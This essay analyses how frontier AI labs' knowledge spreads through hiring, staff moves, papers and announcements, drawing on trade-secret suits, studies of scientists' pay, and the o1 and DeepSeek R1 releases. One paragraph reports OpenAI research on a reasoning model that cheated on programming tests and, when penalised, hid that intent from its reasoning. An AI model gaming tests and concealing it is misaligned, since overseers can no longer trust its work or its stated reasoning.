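# How hiring, staff moves and publishing spread what frontier AI labs know

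## What a frontier lab knows and how it gets out

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the strongest available. Frontier labs include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A lab trains a model on huge amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Only a handful of organisations do this at the top level, according to *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

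These companies are rivals, but they also invest in one another, rent computers from the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Axios (2026), in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, called the result "a single, tightly connected ecosystem". One lab's knowledge can therefore reach another in many ways. Here, "leak" means any passage of a lab's unpublished or costly knowledge to a rival, whether or not it is lawful or intended.

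### How many people can train a frontier model

Nolan wrote in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) that relatively few researchers and engineers have the experience to train and improve frontier models. This is largely because people learn to train a frontier model mainly by working on one, and few employers can pay for the chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at more than ten times the combined spending of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two well-known Chinese developers. Universities can teach the theory but can't offer practice at that scale.

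No good count of these people seems to exist. In May 2025, eight sources gave Reuters figures ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand (report carried by Gulf Times). Those figures were for star contributors whose work can determine whether a model succeeds, a narrower group than everyone who has worked on a big training run. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, wrote of "perhaps only a few hundred people" but gave no source.

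An upper bound is easier to find. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, found 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten AI companies in August 2026, as Nolan reported. The count uses public information, so it may miss some people, but it also includes many engineers who have never worked on a frontier run. If one in ten of them has, which is a guess, the pool is about two thousand. The evidence probably supports nothing more precise than hundreds of people who could lead such a run and low thousands who have worked on one. Zeki puts the yearly growth of research and engineering staff at roughly 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic, so an estimate from 2025 is already out of date.

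Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the pool is far bigger. He said there are "probably many thousands of people that we could find", and perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands in the world, who are capable of this kind of work (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). Altman was losing staff to expensive offers from Meta at the time, and had some reason to talk the price down. But he was also counting people who could do the work if someone gave them the chance, and that wider pool does exist. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had 25,677 different authors in 2025, up from 9,617 in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

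But the money goes to the narrow pool. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) reports that the very largest offers were reserved for the "tiny handful of researchers" who had already built models at the frontier. A lab that pays for this experience is paying for what the person learned at a rival's expense. If raw ability were the scarce thing, the lab could hire a clever physicist instead and learn nothing about its competitors.

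### Five kinds of knowledge

The most complete thing a rival could obtain is the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and the code to run them can use the model without training it. Nobody can memorise the weights. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights, has 37 billion of them active at any one time, according to Epoch AI, and at one byte each those alone would fill 37 gigabytes. A lab's full codebase is much smaller but still far too long to memorise, so a departing employee could take either only as files. When xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, it claimed that former employees had taken source code for its chatbot Grok, GDN Online reported.

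Training methods are the recipes: what data to use, how to reward the model, how to arrange the computation. Some are very short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that among the industry's algorithmic secrets "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", a remark reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the American government for help against espionage, so the price deserves some caution. The size is believable. Take GRPO, a method that DeepSeek developed and published. A model writes several answers to the same question, and a checker gives them scores r₁, r₂ and so on. GRPO then credits answer i with

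(rᵢ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and training pushes the model towards answers with positive credit. Older methods trained a second model to estimate how good an answer should be, and GRPO does without it. A researcher can carry that idea out of the building in memory and type it in again elsewhere. The exact settings for a large run are harder to remember and usually sit in a file.

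Negative results are knowledge of what a lab tried and found not to work. They may be the largest part of what a lab has paid for, because most of the computing budget at AI labs goes to experiments, as Epoch AI notes, and experiments often fail. A new hire who knows that an approach failed elsewhere can save their employer the cost of trying it. Clear published examples are hard to find, but *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi team, 2025) comes close. The team, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained a model to reason without tree search (exploring many branches of a possible solution) or process rewards (scoring each step as well as the final answer). This showed that two elaborate components were unnecessary, not that they fail, but a rival can still save money by skipping them. A negative result fits in a sentence but the evidence behind it doesn't, so a rival that hears only the result may drop an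 idea that would have worked with other settings or a bigger model.

Another kind is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people hold in practice and judgement and that no document fully states. Suppose a team has a dozen ideas that improve a small model. Most will do little for a model a thousand times larger, and testing them all at full size is too expensive. A researcher who has watched many such ideas succeed and fail will choose better than a newcomer, but could not write down a rule for doing it. Copying every file in the company would not capture this knowledge. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats it as something that AI workers carry from firm to firm. The study reconstructs moves between 2010 and 2022 from a database of about 535 million employment records, so it can show who moved but has to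 infer what they knew. Some know-how is also shared across a team that has worked together for years, and one person who leaves takes only part of it.

An existence proof shows that a result can be reached, but not how. OpenAI supplied one in September 2024 with o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). According to Epoch AI, several labs followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power for training. By January 2025, *Kimi k1.5* had reported results that matched o1, including 77.5 on AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab succeeds, the others know that the effort will not be wasted. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven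 months of release despite limited public information.

Neither case isolates the effect of an existence proof. Other labs may well have been working on reasoning before o1 appeared, and OpenAI had said publicly that it used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), so rivals got a hint of the method as well as proof that it could be done. Still, an existence proof is the easiest knowledge to pass on because it consists of one fact.

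### The channels

Papers are the oldest way for this knowledge to get out. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) described how researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code. A paper can explain a method in full, but it conveys judgement poorly, and its authors choose what to leave out.

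Announcements of results reveal less. From a product launch or a test score, rivals learn that something is possible, and perhaps how much it costs to run, but they don't learn the method unless the company explains it.

Job interviews are a less obvious channel. Candidates show what they can do by talking about what they have done, so a lab's knowledge could get out even if nobody changes jobs. Xuechen Li, an engineer at xAI, gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted his understanding of reinforcement learning and of post-training, the later stages of training in which a lab shapes a model's behaviour. OpenAI replied that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets, according to Raed's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

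Researchers who change employers take everything they know with them. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

Former staff who start a company often bring colleagues, and a group that already knows how to work together can bring much of the group know-how that one person leaving alone would lose. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025, according to the Reuters report in the Gulf Times. Staff can also return. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left it in the summer of 2026, and Axios cited a report that she was going back to OpenAI.

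The table shows what each channel can carry, whether or not the law allows it.

| Channel | Weights and code | Training methods | Negative results | Tacit knowledge | Existence proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Only if the lab releases them | Yes, in full if the authors wish | Occasionally | Very little | Yes |
| Announcements of results | No | Hints | No | No | Yes |
| Job interviews | Only if the candidate brings files | In outline | Some | Very little | Yes |
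| Changes of employer | Only if the leaver takes files | Yes | Yes, from memory | Yes, one person's share | Yes |
| New companies founded by former staff | Only if the founders take files | Yes | Yes, from several memories | Yes, sometimes a whole team's | Yes |

Rivals can also learn from researchers' gossip, or train their own models on the outputs of a competitor's, which people in the field loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without revealing its maker's methods, and it works even if nobody at the lab publishes, talks or leaves.

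### Lawful spread and theft

A lab can lawfully read a rival's papers and hire its staff for their skill, but taking its trade secrets is theft. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A formula can still be a trade secret if an employee memorises it instead of copying the file, although memorising it leaves hardly any of the traces that copying does.

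In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI. xAI had accused two former employees of stealing source code while they were in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, but had not claimed that the recruiter told them to, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. In June she dismissed the amended version for good. She wrote that asking candidates about past projects is a "routine" part of hiring and that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they did so, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Lin was judging whether xAI's accusations, as written, made a case against OpenAI, and did not decide what the engineers had taken.

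Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns hardware, not AI models. Apple alleges that one former employee used a login flaw to download dozens of files after he left, including a collection of more than 1,000 pages. It also alleges that OpenAI asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell" sessions, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI has said it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets, according to HR Grapevine (2026), and Apple's claims were untested when it filed them.

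Much of what people can pass to a new employer falls between an answer to a question about their last project and a folder of stolen drawings. It consists mostly of methods and negative results that they remember, and their former employer will struggle to prove that they shared any of it. An employer might prefer to stop people from joining a rival at all, but California does not enforce noncompetes (contract terms that bar an employee from working for a competitor for a time after leaving). Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, reportedly holds some researchers to noncompetes of six to twelve months (Fortune, 2025).

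A lab needs people with scarce skills to stay ahead. It attracts them by letting them publish, and it can hire them from other labs because they are free to leave. But its rivals also learn from it by reading its papers and hiring its staff.

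## Why labs let researchers publish

A paper can give a rival a method that took a lab months to find. Companies still let their scientists publish, and they did so long before the current competition in AI. Gans, Murray and Stern, who study the economics of innovation, called this "an enduring puzzle". Companies allow it in large part because scientists want to publish and employers have to compete for them.

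### Papers as part of a researcher's pay

Employers find it hard to judge a researcher from outside. A CV shows where someone worked, but only colleagues saw most of what they did there, and their manager has no wish to recommend them to a competitor. A paper helps because it names its authors and explains what they did, and other specialists can try the method. A researcher with good papers therefore gets better offers later, and can use those offers to ask for a raise. Papers may also help inside a company, since Gans and colleagues note that industry scientists appear to have career paths tied to publishing success.

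Permission to publish is worth money to a researcher. A lab that withholds it has to pay more than a lab that allows papers, or hire people who care less about publishing or have fewer offers to choose from. This is true only while some other attractive employer allows papers. If all the frontier labs banned them together, researchers couldn't get permission to publish by moving from one to another, and the labs could stop paying extra to make up for the ban. Universities would still allow papers, but they can't offer the same computing power.

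Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the recruitment argument for AI in 2016. He noted that some programmers write free software in their own time partly because it shows their skill and may raise their market value. He thought the same motive strongly influenced many AI researchers and was "probably especially strong among the most capable young researchers", who gain most from showing what they can do.

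If a paper benefits a researcher by improving employers' opinion of them, able newcomers have the most to gain from publishing. A famous researcher's next paper changes few minds, and a mediocre researcher's paper may not help at all. A ban on papers would therefore put off the people a lab would most like to hire before other employers notice them.

Publishing makes researchers more expensive to keep, because a paper that draws attention to a newcomer also brings them offers from rivals. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach warn that scientists who accept lower pay so they can publish may later demand higher wages or leave, if they were publishing mainly to improve their future pay.

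Bostrom argued that a lab has to give up secrecy to attract these people, but not necessarily patents. Google, for example, patented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and also described it in a 2017 paper. Bostrom offered this argument as a judgement about the field and didn't try to measure it, but economists have tried to in other sciences.

### What scientists give up to publish

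Comparing pay across companies doesn't show whether scientists give up pay to be able to publish, because the best scientists tend to get more money and more freedom, so the two seem to go together. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, instead compared different offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship (a temporary research job after the PhD) at leading universities and medical centres. His main sample was 164 job offers to 66 people who had each received more than one, according to Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

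Stern thought openness could push pay in either direction. Scientists may enjoy it and accept less money. But it may also make them more productive, in which case they can bargain for a share of the gain. His model puts the two together:

wage = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S

Here S is 1 if the employer runs its research in the open, scientific way and 0 if it doesn't. The scientist's ability is γ, and β₀ is the value of each unit of ability to an ordinary employer. Openness raises that value by βₛ, and φ is the share of the increase that the scientist receives. The scientist values openness at αₛ per unit of ability. Open employers pay less only if αₛ is greater than φβₛ. The formula also implies that any discount Stern found is smaller than the full value of openness to the scientist, because higher productivity partly offsets the pay cut.

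Stern found that open employers paid less when he compared offers made to the same person. When he ignored who received the offers, open employers seemed to pay slightly more, but the difference was too small to mean anything. The estimate that Williams highlights is −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which is a discount of about 17% (e^(−0.19) ≈ 0.83), though she rounds it to 20%. The discount remained when Stern left out academic jobs, so universities, which pay less than companies for many reasons, can't account for all of it.

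It is less clear why the scientists accepted lower pay. Stern asked whether each employer permitted publication, how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the new recruit could continue earlier research. Jobs with a free choice of projects and good colleagues also paid less, so some of the 17% difference may reflect the value of freedom in general rather than of publishing. Williams also points out that the study doesn't separate a love of science from the wish to build a reputation and get a better job later, which is the motive Bostrom's argument depends on.

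People also differ widely from the average in how much extra pay they would want for giving up publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would hardly give up publishing at any price, but over a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would do so for no extra pay. Candidates who wanted recognition from their peers or hoped to contribute to society wanted more, and those who cared more about money wanted less.

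Their earlier work on 1,400 life scientists shows how to measure such a price. They asked each scientist for the lowest salary they would accept in several industrial research jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. If someone would take $100,000 with permission to publish and $115,000 without it, they value publishing at $15,000. Some of the scientists saw publishing as a burden.

This seems to weaken the recruitment argument. If so many people bound for industry don't mind being unable to publish, a lab could hire them. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) reports similar evidence from an earlier survey, in which PhD students who preferred industry cared less about academic science and more about salary than those who preferred a university.

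In the 2014 study, candidates who thought themselves very able, and those who had trained at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing. A lab that saves money by hiring only people who don't care about papers may therefore end up with weaker staff. The cost of secrecy also depends on how many people the lab needs. Suppose 300 people apply to a secretive lab and 100 of them would give up publishing for no extra pay. If the lab needs 50 people, it can hire them without paying extra. If it needs 200, it must also hire 100 people who want compensation, and if it pays everyone on the same scale, all 200 must get the extra pay that the most demanding of them requires.

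Sauermann and Roach's findings are compatible with Stern's, although their able scientists were expensive even where they could publish. Stern compared two offers to the same person, while Sauermann and Roach also compared different people. In *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (2011), they found that able scientists cost no less than others if they can publish, and cost more if they can't. A lab that allows papers therefore shouldn't expect to hire star researchers cheaply, but it avoids the extra pay they would want if they couldn't publish.

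### How much biologists resemble AI researchers

Like a new PhD choosing between AI labs, Stern's biologists came from elite institutions, had several job offers, and had spent years in a world where papers decide careers. Stern also used offers that employers had really made. Sauermann and Roach relied on what students said they would do, and students can name a high price in a survey without having to act on it. The link with ability is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests partly on how candidates rated themselves.

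Papers may matter less to AI researchers than to biologists, because employers have other ways to judge them. Rival labs all recognize the value of having helped build a famous model, and in a small field former colleagues can say who did the work. Some papers on large models have hundreds of authors, so being one of them proves little. Many engineers at the labs have no PhD and were never part of academia. But AI researchers change jobs often, and a good paper can bring an offer within months, so a reputation is more useful to them than to a biologist who expects to stay in the same job for a decade.

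So the direction of these findings probably applies to AI researchers better than the numbers do. AI researchers plausibly differ widely in how much they mind secrecy, and able newcomers plausibly mind it more, but there is little reason to expect the discount to be 17% for them too.

### A million-dollar offer

Stern's figure still gives a rough idea of the sums involved. Suppose two labs differ only in that one allows papers and the other doesn't. If the secretive lab offers a researcher $1 million a year, the open lab can match it with about $827,000. The secretive lab would have to pay about $1.21 million to match a $1 million offer from the open lab. On these numbers, permission to publish is worth roughly $170,000 to $210,000 a year.

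For a secretive lab with a thousand such researchers, the extra pay comes to about $210 million a year. Amodei valued some single algorithmic secrets at $100 million. If he is even roughly right, secrecy is worth the extra pay once it protects two or three of them a year. But this comparison overstates the value of secrecy, because a rival may learn the same secrets anyway by hiring someone who knows them. Secrecy might then keep a method from rivals for only some extra months, and the lab should count only what those months are worth.

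Now suppose a rival offers $10 million to the same researcher, who earns $1 million at an open lab. The researcher would want about 21% more to give up publishing, and the rival is offering 900% more, so hardly anyone would stay just to publish.

If the open lab can also pay millions, it matters whether the discount is a percentage or a fixed sum. At 17%, the open lab could match the $10 million with about $8.3 million. If permission to publish is worth a fixed $173,000, it would have to pay about $9.8 million. In Stern's formula, ability, γ, multiplies both parts of the wage, so if someone earns ten times as much because they are ten times as able, the discount stays at 17%. If competition has instead made the same ability ten times as valuable, only β₀ has risen, and the discount shrinks to 1.7%. The second case looks more like a bidding war, since researchers don't become ten times as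 able in the year or two it can take for the price of their ability to rise that much.

Newcomers, though, publish partly for the chance of a big offer, and that chance becomes more valuable as offers grow. Suppose a paper raises their chance of moving from a $1 million job to a better one by two percentage points. If the better job pays $2 million, the paper is worth an average of $20,000 a year to them. If it pays $10 million, the paper is worth $180,000. Very high pay at the top therefore makes publishing more important to people who hope for such offers, even as it becomes less important to those who already have them. This fits Bostrom's view that the young care most about publishing, and it suggests that a lab could more easily pay its stars not to publish than its most ambitious juniors.

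### OpenAI, Facebook and Apple

The best direct evidence that an AI lab saw publishing as a way to recruit comes from an email Ilya Sutskever sent on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI announced its founding. He told his fellow co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was definitely the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it.

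The email is useful evidence because Sutskever was writing privately to colleagues and had no candidates to impress. In public, openness was part of OpenAI's identity, as Bostrom observed at the time, but Sutskever treated it as a temporary recruiting tool. However, the evidence is a single sentence from one founder, who had no figures on whether openness helped recruiting. OpenAI also did not rely on openness alone. In December 2015, after hearing that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff, Altman proposed to Musk that they raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

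In December 2013 Facebook announced that Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and a pioneer of neural networks that recognise images, would run its new AI laboratory. Facebook accepted the conditions that LeCun later said he had set before agreeing: he would stay in New York, he would keep his university post, and the laboratory would do its research in the open.

LeCun was already famous and didn't need more papers to find a job, so signalling can't explain much of why he wanted open research for himself. But he had to fill a laboratory with people who weren't famous yet, many of them from universities. The promise of open research in the terms of his appointment applied to them too, so it also served as a recruitment offer.

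Apple was known for secrecy, and its AI researchers published almost nothing until the company changed its policy in late 2016. That October it hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct AI research. In December he told a leading machine-learning conference that Apple's researchers could now publish. Within weeks they released a first paper, on making computer-generated pictures realistic enough to train image-recognition software.

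Apple may have relaxed its secrecy because it was losing too many recruits. The timing fits, but Apple released no hiring figures from before and after the change, and the arrival of a well-known professor could have attracted people by itself. The change was also only partial. When Apple started an online machine-learning journal in 2017, it credited many of the early articles to teams rather than named people. An article by "the Siri team" improves Apple's reputation but does little to make a young researcher known to other employers.

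### Other reasons to publish

Recruitment is only one reason companies publish research. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies of publishing by companies and found five incentives: attracting and keeping researchers, gaining access to outside knowledge, supporting patents and other intellectual property, building the company's reputation, and helping to sell its products.

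Access to outside knowledge may be the most important of these for a research lab. Bostrom mentions what economists call absorptive capacity, which means that a company that does original research is better able to understand and use other people's. That is a reason to do research, but a company could do it in secret. Hicks (1995) argued in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge* that scientists and engineers in different organisations barter knowledge, and that a company needs a technical reputation before others will trade with it. Papers build that reputation and show outsiders that the company has tacit knowledge.

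On this view, a paper partly advertises the knowledge it leaves out. A university group that reads about a new training method may want to talk to the people who made it work, and will have something to tell them in return. A company that stops publishing therefore loses recruits, and its existing staff also hear less from outside researchers.

Some products also become more valuable when an idea spreads. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to reach ore it couldn't dig up before. Its rivals can copy the technique, but the company still profits because it owns the ore. Facebook was in a similar position in 2013. It earned its money from advertising on a social network, and a better way to recognise photographs improved that network even if other companies used the same method. OpenAI had nothing to sell in early 2016, so a rival that copied its methods couldn't take away any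 customers. Bostrom adds that copying takes time and effort, so even a company that publishes at once has the idea to itself for a while.

These motives overlap, but they favour different kinds of openness. A lab that wants to attract researchers should put their names on papers and let them speak at conferences. A lab that wants more people to use its software can release the code without saying who wrote it. A lab that wants to barter knowledge may do as well with informal talks as with papers or code. LeCun's terms and Sutskever's email point to recruitment, while concern for the company's reputation seems a likelier motive for Apple's unsigned articles. None of these cases shows how much a lab would have published if researchers hadn't cared about publishing, so we can't work out from them how much of the openness came from competition for staff.

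The balance can also shift as a technology gets closer to the market. Williams describes a 2008 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, which starts from Stern's wage discount. Suppose a line of research must pass through ten stages to produce a drug worth $10 billion. If each stage has an even chance of success, and ignoring the cost of later stages, the project is worth about $10 million at the start (10 billion divided by 2¹⁰) and $5 billion at the last stage. Early on, it makes sense to give scientists the freedom they like and pay them less. By the last stage, wages are tiny compared with the drug's value, so the owner will want control even if that means paying scientists more.

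The model is about who chooses projects, but its reasoning also applies to who may publish. Letting researchers publish saves a lab about the same amount on salaries however close its work is to market, but a leaked method costs the lab more as the product gets nearer. In 2016, before OpenAI had a product, Sutskever expected it to share less as its work progressed. OpenAI and Anthropic now make most of their money from their models, so a paper that helps a rival build a better one can lose them customers, which Facebook's early papers could not do.

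## What labs publish now, and what their announcements reveal

Frontier labs still publish papers, but they hold back much of the work that could help a rival train a better model. They also announce striking results without explaining how they got them, though these announcements can still contain clues for rivals.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on publishing any paper on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) that it considered strategic. Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish,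 according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. The lab also stopped some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems because it didn't want to seem hostile. A paper showing that Gemini lost to GPT-4 on a test would hardly help anyone train a model, so part of this secrecy protects Google's reputation rather than its methods.

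DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research, Nolan reported. It also said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process tells researchers early which work they can publish, according to *Shifting Tides*, a post on joshuaberkowitz.us that summarises the newspaper's report. But a lab could publish that many papers and still withhold the few that competitors most want. One researcher at the lab told the newspaper they couldn't picture DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today, a remark Márquez repeats in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Outsiders can't check how many papers the embargo has delayed, because the account comes from people at the lab, not a published policy.

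Later that year, Meta began requiring an additional review of papers from FAIR, the laboratory that LeCun had built on a promise of open research. Huang and Weinberg (2025) reported the change in The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Meta wanted FAIR to do more for its products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. In September, LeCun told colleagues that perhaps he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist. He was reacting both to the new rules and to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

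A Meta spokesperson said the company had not prevented researchers from publishing, according to *FAIR*, an article from the German technology site heise. That may be true even if the complaints are fair, because an extra review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them without a ban.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2023, OpenAI stopped explaining how it trains its main models. Its technical report on GPT-4 contained test scores and a long account of the model's risks, but not the model's size, training data, hardware or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

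In the same month, Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI. It also said that it tries to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, even when it publishes nothing about the method. Anthropic's stated reason was safety, but the policy also protects its business, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason counts.

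OpenAI and Anthropic both publish in detail on safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2024 each described using a sparse autoencoder on one of its own commercial models, GPT-4 for OpenAI and Claude 3 Sonnet for Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of simpler patterns, many of which a person can recognise. One pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Other researchers could learn from these papers how to build the autoencoder, but not how either company had trained the model it studied.

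Researchers in these fields can therefore build a public reputation more easily than colleagues who work on training. The labs lose little by allowing this, because few customers choose a chatbot based on how well its maker understands its inner workings.

Safety papers can still help a rival train a model. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that learned to cheat while training on programming problems. It passed the tests without solving the problems, and often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to do so. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI published this as a safety warning, but another lab training a reasoning model can also use it to avoid an obvious remedy that doesn't work.

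### Measured trends

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score dropped by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Companies tended to disclose how they tested their models' abilities and risks, but said much less about training data and computing power. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and more.

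The average score exaggerates the change. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Based on the published scores, the average would be about 49 without those four companies, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall. Some individual changes are easier to interpret. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time, and Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5. The index also covers energy use and customer policies, which are of little help to a rival, so it is only a rough guide to how much technical knowledge gets out.

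Published AI papers have become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. It found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. This is consistent with the trend at the labs, because the study couldn't include papers that a lab had held back, and the papers a lab releases are probably those containing the least it wants to keep secret.

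Company funding also remains common in published research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. It has since fallen by 14%, which would put it near 9.5%. The conferences have grown so fast that a slightly smaller share probably still means more papers. The labs seem to have kept publishing, but more selectively.

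### What OpenAI gave away with o1

A lab that keeps a method secret can still show what the method achieves. OpenAI did this when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. Two charts showed o1's score on AIME problems rising steadily with computing power, which OpenAI used in one chart for training and in the other for letting the finished model think for longer. The computing axes had no numbers, so rivals could see that more computing power would help but not how much they would need.

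OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought. In these, o1 tried an approach, found a mistake and started again, so rivals could see what successful reasoning looked like. But OpenAI hid the full chains from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals could otherwise have collected them in bulk and trained on them. OpenAI didn't say what it had rewarded in training, what problems it had used, or whether o1 searched through many possible solutions.

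DeepSeek published its own answers to these questions 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Its R1 paper starts with R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a language model it already had. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran its code against tests for programming problems. The model was rewarded for correct results and for using the right format, but not for individual steps of reasoning. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer chains of thought and recheck its work, although nobody had given it examples of how to do so.

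R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning, then trained it on a large set of selected answers, then used reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, about the same as o1.

DeepSeek also described two approaches that failed, which companies rarely do. It tried scoring each step of a solution, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the scoring. It also tried tree search, but text offers far more possible next moves than a game such as chess, and the search tended to get stuck. DeepSeek said other teams might still make these ideas work.

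Both ideas were reasonable guesses about how o1 worked. OpenAI had published research in 2023 on rewarding each step of a solution, and many outsiders suspected that o1 used something similar. A rival that followed those clues could have lost months. Competitors can therefore learn the right general direction from an announcement that omits the method, but still waste money working out the details.

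It isn't clear how much o1 helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published its learning algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and was already using it on mathematics. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. If DeepSeek's account is right, o1 at most helped it decide where to put its effort, and it had to work out the reward, the starting examples and the order of training for itself.

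Other researchers could use R1's method much sooner. Within a week, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned an arithmetic game, using less than $30 of computing. Their model was much simpler than R1, but it showed that the paper contained enough detail for others to start work.

DeepMind's six-month embargo is longer than the gap between the releases of o1 and R1. If a lab delays a paper that long, a competitor may publish the idea first.

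### Mathematics from unreleased models

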